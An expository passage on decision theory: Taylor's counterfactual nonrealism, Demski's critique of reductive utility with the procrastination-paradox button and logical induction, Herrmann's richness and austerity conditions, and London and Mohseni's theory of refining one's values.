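Taylor assumes rewards that the agent can observe and leaves goals about unobserved things for later work, so her theory doesn't yet cover the woman who wants her savings to keep a school open after her death. One could give each history the average utility of the worlds it might belong to, as with the robot and the diamond. But the agent would need beliefs about differences it could never test, such as whether a friend is loyal or a perfect deceiver. Taylor allows an agent to hold beliefs it can't test, but she doesn't explain how those beliefs would affect its decisions.

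The account also has only one agent, so Taylor calls it "near-solipsistic." It treats the twin and the Predictor as parts of the agent's surroundings. She says a fuller theory would have to define what it means for other agents to exist, and how one person can be part of a larger agent such as an organization.

Some of Taylor's readers objected that a third-person description overrides a first-person one. They argued that if an outsider can predict your choice from the laws of physics, your sense that the choice is open is an illusion, just as you are not a millionaire if you feel like a million dollars but have no money in the bank. Taylor replied that the two descriptions belong to different standpoints, like two measurements of speed in relativity. Before she wrote her article, she could truly say that it was not yet determined whether she would write it, and afterwards that it was. She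 added that every supposedly third-person view is somebody's view from another time and place.

The critic answered that if determinism is true, the article was already determined before Taylor wrote it, so her earlier belief was false. Taylor then said "already happened" would have been clearer than "determined". With that wording, her example is correct but no longer relevant to determinism, which is about what must happen later. Her better argument is that the agent can't use the outsider's prediction while it is deciding. This shows that an agent can consistently treat its options as open, but not that its standpoint is more basic than the outsider's. Taylor says her disagreement with physics-first accounts is mainly about metaphysics and is unlikely to affect anyone's experimental predictions.

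### Taylor's later views

In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Taylor calls the position behind her rule counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. While deciding, the agent simply doesn't know which action it will take. This view makes it hard to judge anyone else's choice. An engineer who has run a faulty robot's program knows that it takes the five. To the engineer, "if it takes the ten, it gets nothing" is just as true as "if it takes the ten, it gets $10", so she can't use these conditionals to show that the robot chose badly.

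Taylor therefore came to prefer a second position, in which an agent's source code depends on its policy. Suppose a robot reads its own code, A, and then turns left. If it had turned right, its code would have been different, so it would not have read A. With this position, we don't have to imagine that A produces an output it doesn't produce. The position also supports choosing a whole policy, as Dai's theory does, which removes the inconsistency in counterfactual mugging.

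A reader objected that a world in which the robot has different code might be very different from ours. Suppose turning left has always given a reward of 10 and turning right would give 5. The most likely world in which a robot with this experience turns right might be one where turning right gives 100, and the robot might then turn right for that reason. Taylor replied that it is even stranger to imagine that a program designed to maximize reward turns right when left is obviously better. Her reply is a fair criticism of the alternative, but it doesn't show that her robot would choose well.

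Taylor later moved back towards nonrealism, though without much confidence, after modelling the five-and-ten problem in linear logic. In this logic, a premise can be used up, as a dollar is when you buy a chocolate bar from a machine. Taking either bill uses up the starting situation, so the agent can take the five or the ten but not both. It can conclude that its program outputs "ten" only after taking the ten. Before acting, it can construct a proof that leads to $5 or one that leads to $10, but there is no further fact about what the other choice would have brought. Taylor later said that she still endorsed this model, but that her original framework was somewhat underspecified or problematic in places.

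In August 2025 Taylor published an essay that moves much further from critical agentialism. It rejects free will and doubts that there is generally a fact about which action would best achieve an agent's goal. It suggests making statistical predictions about which agents succeed, for example about which habits go with success in business, instead of advising an agent. Taylor cites *Decisions are not about changing the world*, which treats people as automatons who learn what world they live in when they seem to make a choice. She doesn't fully endorse every position in her essay, but says writing it made her more inclined to believe them.

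The two accounts differ over what an agent is. The 2025 essay argues that if an agent is a particular physical configuration, then given the same physics and inputs it can do only one thing. In 2020 Taylor avoided this conclusion by saying that the agent runs on a computer but is not identical to it. Her tests for "I effectively run on C" can't settle which view is right, because an agent that is C and one that merely runs on C would observe and do the same things.

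## The dispute over worlds and events, 2020–2026

Taylor started from the agent and needed a new decision rule. In the same year, another researcher at the institute where she had worked argued that nothing new was required, because Jeffrey and Bolker had already supplied the mathematics. Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, calls the view he opposes "reductive utility". It has three tenets:

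- The worlds that an agent's beliefs are about are, more or less, the possible physical configurations of the universe.
- A rational agent's preferences come from a function that assigns a number to each world.
- A computer program could calculate that function.

Demski had heard people defend this view in conversation but could not recall seeing it in print, and he worried that he was attacking a straw man. Savage did not hold it, since his states leave out physical details that don't matter to the decision and he never required a program to calculate utility. Dai's theory comes closer because its utility function covers everything that happens in a world, but its worlds are programs rather than arrangements of matter.

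### Beliefs and values without complete worlds

According to the first tenet, the universe consists of some basic stuff, such as quarks or vibrating strings, and a long list of independent statements about this stuff settles every other fact. Demski calls this standpoint the "view from nowhere", a phrase from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. He replies that an agent's beliefs are about whatever it can think about. The agent infers quarks from what it senses, just as it infers tables and chairs, so there is no special reason to treat its beliefs as being about quarks rather than tables and chairs. It may still conclude that everything consists of quarks. Bolker's atomless algebra, which contains no complete worlds, suits Demski's view.

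Ben Pace, who reviewed the essay, wrote that he had held the reductive view until he read it. He said he could have woken up in Harry Potter's world, and he thinks he would still have been able to act there. His starting point therefore can't already contain the laws of physics. This is a good argument against the first tenet but a weaker one against worlds in general, because a world-first theorist can add worlds with magic to her list.

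The second tenet allows an agent to care about things it never observes, as most people do. But it also implies that someone who knew every physical fact would have to be certain how good the world was. If there are moral facts, they have to follow from the physical ones. The utility function must also identify the things the agent cares about from a description that never mentions them. For the woman who leaves her savings to a village school, it would have to identify schools from the positions of particles.

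Demski would attach the number directly to "the school is open in ten years". More specific propositions, such as "the school is open and has a new roof", get numbers too, and these must average out correctly, but none of them has to be calculated from the utilities of complete worlds. He doubts that people have utility functions, even approximately, and finds it much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions. This is a more realistic account of the woman's thinking, but it still requires her to recognize a school. That recognition is now part of forming her beliefs rather than part of her utility function, because she has to judge how likely it is that the school is open, given what she sees.

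### The button

People accept the third tenet because an agent has to use its utility function, and it is hard to see how it could use one that it can't compute. Demski thinks that requiring a computable utility function excludes more than it seems to. In his example, which comes from a puzzle called the procrastination paradox, you get 10 units of utility for pressing a button on any day, and −10 if you never press it. Waiting one more day doesn't reduce the utility you get for pressing it, but if you wait every day, you get −10.

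A complete history can be written as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day you press the button and a 0 on every other day. If you press it on the fourth day, the string begins 0001. A program that calculates utility could read the digits in order and print 10 when it finds a 1. But if the history contains only 0s, the program can never stop and print −10.

No cleverer program can do better. To compute the function, a program must stop and print a number within any requested distance of the right answer, say 1. Suppose it reads a million 0s, stops and prints −10. It would have printed the same number for a history of a million 0s followed by a 1, where the right answer is 10. Reading your source code as well wouldn't always help, because you can't always tell from a program's code whether it will ever do something.

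A computable utility function therefore can't depend too much on what happens after any given point. Discounted rewards meet this condition. If a reward of 0 or 1 on day t is multiplied by 1/2ᵗ, a program can compute the total to within 1/1,024 from the first ten days. The St. Petersburg game doesn't meet it, because after any number of tails the prize still has no upper limit.

A defender of reductive utility can welcome this result as ruling out a troublesome kind of preference. Wyeth and Hutter's theorem also needed continuous utility to guarantee that a best policy exists. But some ordinary wishes have the same form as the button example. A man may want his language never to die out, for instance, and no number of centuries of people speaking it would settle whether he gets his wish. It would be odd to call him irrational because of what a program can calculate.

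### Updating an estimate

To act, the agent needs only a current expected utility and a way to revise it, not an evaluation of a complete history. In Demski's example, the agent starts with a probability of pressing the button at each time and a probability of never pressing it. For illustration, the probability of pressing it on day t could be 1/2ᵗ⁺¹, which is 1/4 for the first day, 1/8 for the second and so on. These add up to 1/2, which leaves 1/2 for never pressing it.

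After n days without a press, the probabilities of the remaining days add up to 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, and never pressing still has its original 1/2. The chance of an eventual press is therefore

(1/2ⁿ⁺¹) / (1/2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1/2) = 1 / (2ⁿ + 1).

The expected utility is 10 times this chance minus 10 times the chance of never pressing.

| Days without a press | Chance of an eventual press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
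| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

Each of these numbers is quick to calculate, and together they satisfy Jeffrey's formula. At the start, there is a 1/4 chance of a press on the first day, worth 10, and a 3/4 chance of reaching the second row of the table, worth −10/3. The average is 2.5 − 2.5 = 0, as in the first row. An agent that controls the button will press it at once, since 10 is more than 0. Demski claims to have shown that an agent can consistently update preferences of this kind, but not to have solved the procrastination paradox.

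The example counts against the third tenet but not the other two. "The first press is on day 3" is a complete history of the button, and the calculation uses ordinary probabilities for such histories. "Never pressed" has a probability of 1/2, and nothing in the example divides it further, so fitting Bolker's theorem would require adding endless detail, such as a coin toss every day. Demski acknowledges that someone who believes in worlds could also drop the demand for a computable function and ask only for computable estimates.

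### An estimate in place of a function

Demski ultimately prefers logical induction to the axioms of Jeffrey and Bolker. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to statements, including mathematical ones that nobody has proved or disproved, and revising those probabilities as more calculation becomes possible. Its standard of coherence lets an agent revise its expectations in any way, as long as they are not too easy to exploit with a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. For example, if someone will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't, a bookmaker can sell her both and make 20p for certain.

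Utility then becomes a quantity that the agent keeps estimating, as it might estimate a distant digit of π. There need not be a function from worlds to numbers for the estimates to match. This gives the agent a good deal of freedom, and Demski points out that the agent can misuse it when delay has some real benefit.

Suppose the prize for pressing the button starts at 10 and grows by 10 per cent a day, while never pressing it is still worth −10. An agent that is 99 per cent sure it will eventually press the button expects at least 0.99 × 11 − 0.01 × 10 = 10.79 from waiting, which is more than 10, so it waits. The next day the prize is 11, and if the agent is still 99 per cent sure, it waits again. It may do this forever and end up with −10. The agent in the table could not stay so confident, because its probability of ever pressing the button falls with every idle day. Logical induction does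 not ensure this fall, because it guarantees true beliefs only about questions that a computation can settle, and no finite number of idle days rules out "I will press it one day".

Demski accepts that an agent like this is coherent, and says that such reasoning is "necessarily fallible". He adds that its builders might object strongly to its behaviour, and leaves open how they could correct it. This is a considerable concession, because the button was supposed to show that an agent can have preferences about the endless future and still act sensibly, but in the harder version coherence alone doesn't prevent the worst result.

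### The random program

A reviewer on LessWrong criticized Demski's essay, questioning whether evaluating events is any easier than evaluating worlds. The reviewer replaced the agent's simple probabilities with a process in which coin tosses determine a random computer program at the beginning of time. The program then runs, and on day n a machine presses the button if the program halts after exactly n steps.

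The probability of a press on any particular day is easy to work out. A program can read only so much of its own code in n steps, so one can run every possible beginning for n steps and count how many halt. The probability that there is ever a press is the probability that a random program halts, called Chaitin's constant, and no program can compute it. Suppose that after a million steps, programs with a total probability of 0.55 have halted and programs with a total probability of 0.2 are known to be stuck in loops. The chance of an eventual press is then between 0.55 and 0.8, and the expected utility is between 1 and 6. More computation will raise the lower figure, but no general method can tell which of the remaining programs will halt, so one can't narrow the range as far as one likes.

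An agent offered a guaranteed 3 units in exchange for the button's outcome would need to know where between 1 and 6 the value of pressing lies. Jeffrey's framework does not help the agent find this value, even though the proposition it has to evaluate is simply that the button will be pressed. This is a sound objection to the view that moving from worlds to events makes utility computable in general. But Demski claimed only that updating can be easy in some cases where the utility function is uncomputable, and he warned that complicated probabilities could make it extremely difficult. He would also let the agent settle on an estimate in that range and revise it later, but he then needs a reason to trust the estimate, and the reviewer remained unconvinced that logical induction provides one.

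If both the utility of complete histories and the probabilities are computable, an agent can compute the expected utility of continuing from wherever it is. The example of the button with simple probabilities shows that the reverse is false. Requiring only computable estimates therefore admits every agent that reductive utility admits, and some others. The reviewer doubts that the others are worth the added difficulty, and would rather understand computable utility functions thoroughly before generalizing. This is reasonable research advice, but it gives no reason to think that the man who wants his language to survive is mistaken.

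The reviewer agrees with Demski that utility should not depend on a description in terms of microscopic physics, since new physics would then cause an ontological crisis. But the reviewer considers Jeffrey's framework neither sufficient nor necessary for solving this problem. It is insufficient because it does not specify the propositions' language or how their desirability changes with observation, and because nobody has proved that an agent built this way would do well.

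De Blanc's agent, which wants to keep a region of space warm, illustrates the gap. If the agent thinks in propositions, it can learn quantum physics and still rank "the region is warm" where it did before. The desirability of a new proposition about quantum fields is then an average over "warm" and "not warm", weighted by how likely each is if the new proposition is true. De Blanc's translation of utilities had the same form. In both cases someone has to supply the weights, and Jeffrey's axioms require only that they be consistent.

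The reviewer argues that the framework is unnecessary because infra-Bayesian physicalism also handles changes in physics and keeps a utility function. The reviewer concedes that the monotonicity principle is a drawback of that theory, so the review shows that there is an alternative without showing that it is better.

### Three claims in one

Demski later admitted that he had made reductive utility more extreme than it had to be. One reader could not remember why computability was part of the view at all. Demski explained that another researcher had said something similar to him around 2019, and that he had wanted to make three separate points:

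- One can define beliefs on events without first defining worlds.
- One can define utility on events in the same way.
- Uncomputable utility functions look strange if utility belongs to worlds, but much less so if it is a coherent set of expectations about events.

He had set up what he called "a false dichotomy for illustration" rather than arguing for each. He also credited most of the essay's insights to Jeffrey.

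The claims in this dispute can be separated. Someone can accept that beliefs are about tables as much as quarks and still think there are complete worlds, some with tables and some without. She can also believe in worlds and allow that their utilities may be uncomputable.

The mathematics does not require a choice between worlds and events either, since Jeffrey showed how to add a utility function on worlds to his theory. For this reason, Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, thinks that philosophers sometimes exaggerate the importance of Bolker's atomless algebra. Demski's second point is more plausible as a claim about which of the two an agent has to work with, since people decide whether to take an umbrella without first calculating the value of a whole universe.

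### Richness and austerity

Herrmann's dissertation offers a different reason to prefer propositions. He wants a decision theory for an agent who regards herself as part of nature, and proposes two conditions for it. The richness condition requires the model to include all of her reasoning and to treat propositions about herself in the same way as propositions about anything else. The austerity condition requires the model to contain only what she thinks is possible. What counts as natural depends on her own beliefs, so her model may include angels unless she is certain that there are none.

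In February 2025 Herrmann, Aydin Mohseni and Ben Levinstein presented the same two conditions to a wider audience in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*. They argue that Savage's theory violates richness because an agent has no probabilities for her own acts, and violates austerity because she must rank acts such as "nuclear war if it rains, an alien attack if it doesn't".

Herrmann develops an argument of Jeffrey's about an act that brings war if it rains and peace if it doesn't. Before a woman could take this act seriously, she would have to change her mind about what causes wars. If the model leaves out this change, it omits some of her reasoning and violates richness. If the model includes it, she is evaluating the act with beliefs she doesn't hold, which violates austerity. This objection goes further than calling such acts strange, because Savage wanted to use her preferences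 to measure her beliefs, and seriously considering the act would change those beliefs.

Jeffrey's agent ranks "there will be a war or fine weather" instead, which does not connect the two. Herrmann shows that this changes what consistency requires. Suppose that the woman would rather receive a billion dollars than have fine weather next week. In Savage's theory, she must then prefer "war if the coin lands heads, a billion dollars if not" to "war if the coin lands heads, fine weather if not". In Jeffrey's theory, she may prefer "war or fine weather" to "war or a billion dollars". To see why, take these invented figures and assume that at most one of the three will happen:

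| | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| War | 0.01 | −1,000 |
| Fine weather | 0.5 | 1 |
| A billion dollars | 0.000001 | 100 |

"War or fine weather" has a desirability of (−10 + 0.5) / 0.51, or about −19, because fine weather is much more likely than war. "War or a billion dollars" has a desirability of almost −1,000, because anyone who learned that one of these was going to happen should expect the war. The woman isn't being inconsistent, because the desirability of each proposition depends on how likely its outcomes are, whereas a coin toss would give both prizes the same chance.

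Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein also distinguish a framework for describing an agent from a rule for choosing. Causal decision theorists such as Joyce use Jeffrey's framework without his rule, so someone can accept all the usual criticisms of the rule and still prefer the framework.

### Objections to the two conditions

One reader of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* asked how austerity fits with thinking about what would have happened if one had chosen differently. If a woman is certain that she went into room A, "I go into room B" is no longer possible for her, so under austerity it should drop out of the model. Yet people learn from thinking about choices they didn't make.

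Herrmann and his co-authors reply with an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two rooms, one containing $100 and the other nothing, and learns after each choice what was in both. When she says "I should have gone into room B", the useful part of her thought is about the next pair of rooms, which may be similar. They admit that not every such thought can be treated as a lesson for the future. The reader then brought up counterfactual mugging. Once the coin has landed heads, an austere agent can't include tails in her model, so she can't represent the million dollars that would justify paying $10. If the choice will never come up again, she has no lesson to learn from it either. Anyone who thinks Dai's agent is right to pay must reject austerity, at least in its strict form.

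Another reader defended Savage's theory by arguing that states can include facts about the agent, because in Savage's mathematics an act is whatever the agent ranks and a state is whatever determines an outcome when combined with an act. This is correct for many facts, such as what she will believe tomorrow, but it works less well for the act she is now choosing. Adding whether she takes the umbrella turns the two states in the umbrella problem into four. Leaving it at home must then have an outcome in the state "it rains and she takes the umbrella", which is a contradiction. Adding states also gives her more functions to rank, so making the theory richer makes it less austere.

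The same reader thought that Jeffrey's theory requires more than Savage's in another respect, because the agent must have preferences among a highly structured set of propositions. A third reader wondered why anyone needs Bolker's theorem. One could take the laws of probability and Jeffrey's formula for "X or Y" as the axioms, and set the desirability of whatever is certain to 0, which leaves only the unit of measurement arbitrary. This is much simpler, and a finite algebra would be enough. But probability and desirability are then basic, as they were for Easwaran, rather than derived from preferences. Someone who thinks beliefs and desires are real will not object to that.

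The hardest case for richness involves the word "today". An agent wakes on seven days, and each day she chooses between two envelopes and then forgets her choice. After the first day, the money is always in the envelope she did not choose the day before, so if she always chooses the same envelope, the money will be in the other one on the last six days. The reader who proposed the case argued that no probability for "the money is in envelope 1 today" can guide her well, and that the sentence therefore does not express a proposition, even if it seems meaningful to her.

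The co-authors answered that "today" needs a precise meaning, which existing theories of self-locating belief might supply, and that some cases may have no stable answer. But this case has one if the agent can toss a coin. If she chooses at random each day, the money is equally likely to be in either envelope from the second day on, so a probability of one-half is correct for those days. The problem arises when she chooses predictably and can't take account of her own habits. If anything, this supports the richness condition, because she lacks a belief about herself.

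### Which propositions are up to the agent

Herrmann thinks Jeffrey's own theory does not fully satisfy richness. The woman with the umbrella can choose whether to take it but not whether it rains, and her algebra does not mark this difference. A theorist has to add a list of her options from outside, even though working out what she can do is part of her reasoning.

Herrmann proposes, roughly, that an agent takes herself to control something if her probabilities track her desires. Suppose the woman expects to learn more about how much she would like having the umbrella with her, and expects that the more appealing this seems, the more likely she will be to take it. She does not expect rain to become less likely, however much she comes to dislike the thought of getting wet. Control is then a pattern in her beliefs about herself, and she can find it without assuming that she stands outside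 the laws of nature.

This fits an agent-first foundation well, because it defines an option by what the agent believes. It also raises a problem for deriving everything from preference. Herrmann assumes that the agent has a unique probability function, which Bolker's axioms do not provide. If control depends on how probabilities change, the agent's preferences alone may not determine what she believes she controls. The account needs one of the usual additions, such as a separate ranking of propositions by confidence, for more than mathematical convenience.

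### Finding out what one values

In Bolker's algebra, a proposition can be divided without end. London and Mohseni (2025) use this property in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* to describe people who are unsure of their own values. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and prepare to fight over it. On reflection, the arborist realizes that he wants the seeds, and the baker realizes that she wants the rind. "Share the orange" turns out to include several arrangements, one of which gives both what they want.

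In the process London and Mohseni call refinement, the agent begins with a coarse set of propositions and splits an act A into two more specific ones, A₁ and A₂. She doesn't know beforehand how much she will value each, but she assigns probabilities to the values she might give them. London and Mohseni require her present utility for A to equal the utility she expects it to have after reflection. If she expected to like A less, she should already have lowered her estimate. They also require her to think it possible that A₁ and A₂ will differ in value.

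Suppose that sharing the orange is the baker's best option and is worth 5 to her. She thinks there is an even chance that reflection will reveal nothing new. Otherwise, she will discover two equally likely ways of sharing it, one worth 8 and the other worth 2. Their average is still 5, so her present estimate is correct, but she will be able to pick the better one. Reflection followed by choice is worth

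½ × 5 + ½ × 8 = 6.5,

and she should think it over first if doing so costs less than 1.5.

London and Mohseni prove that the same holds in general. The higher of two numbers is at least as great as any average of them, and greater if they differ, so under their conditions free reflection on one's best option always has a positive expected value. The argument is similar to the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free evidence about the world can't lower expected utility. If each round of reflection takes the same effort and brings less than the last, the agent should stop when the expected gain from another round no longer outweighs the effort. London and Mohseni conclude that rational choice has two stages, and that maximizing is the second.

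Their model also lets the probability of an act change when the agent looks at the act more closely, which Karni and Vierø's rule for new possibilities would not allow. For example, the baker may decide that sharing is more likely than she had supposed once she sees how easily they could agree.

Reflection can also help someone whose values conflict. A man may feel that telling a friend the truth about her novel would be honest but unkind, and that praising it would be kind but dishonest. He might then distinguish telling her bluntly at dinner from telling her gently the next day, and find that the second is kinder and more honest than anything else he had considered. He can choose it without deciding how to weigh honesty against kindness. The theorem about such dilemmas is weaker than it sounds, because it assumes that the man gives some probability to finding such an option and concludes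 only that he may find one.

London and Mohseni then consider two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If one player refines an act, the players may discover a version that both prefer, and the best equilibrium of the new game has a positive expected total payoff. The result does not apply to chess or poker, whose rules keep the players opposed. The proof also assumes that a version that turns out better for one player doesn't tend to be worse for the other, so it excludes many of the most bitter conflicts.

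For bargaining, they use John Nash's solution, which picks the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. If the arborist cares only about seeds and the baker only about rind, each gets half of what they want when they cut the orange in two, and all of it when they divide it by parts. The proof for less extreme cases assumes that neither side can lose when more agreements become possible. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky showed in 1975 that this is not true of Nash's solution in general. The main result still holds if neither side has reason beforehand to expect a better deal than the other. When the product of gains is higher than under an equal split, the sum is also higher, and each side can then expect half of the increase.

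None of this proves that Jeffrey's framework is right. London and Mohseni suspect that similar theorems hold in Savage's framework and in von Neumann and Morgenstern's, although propositions make refinement easier to describe. Their results also depend on the question Herrmann raised about options. The woman considering health insurance can refine "buy the insurance" into "buy it and stay well", worth 4, and "buy it and fall ill", worth −2. If she could choose between these, buying would be worth 4 to her instead of 2.2, but staying well is not up to her. The baker is in a similar position, since she gets the rind only if the arborist agrees. The theorem holds for refinements that the agent can carry out, and an algebra of propositions does not by itself distinguish those from the rest.
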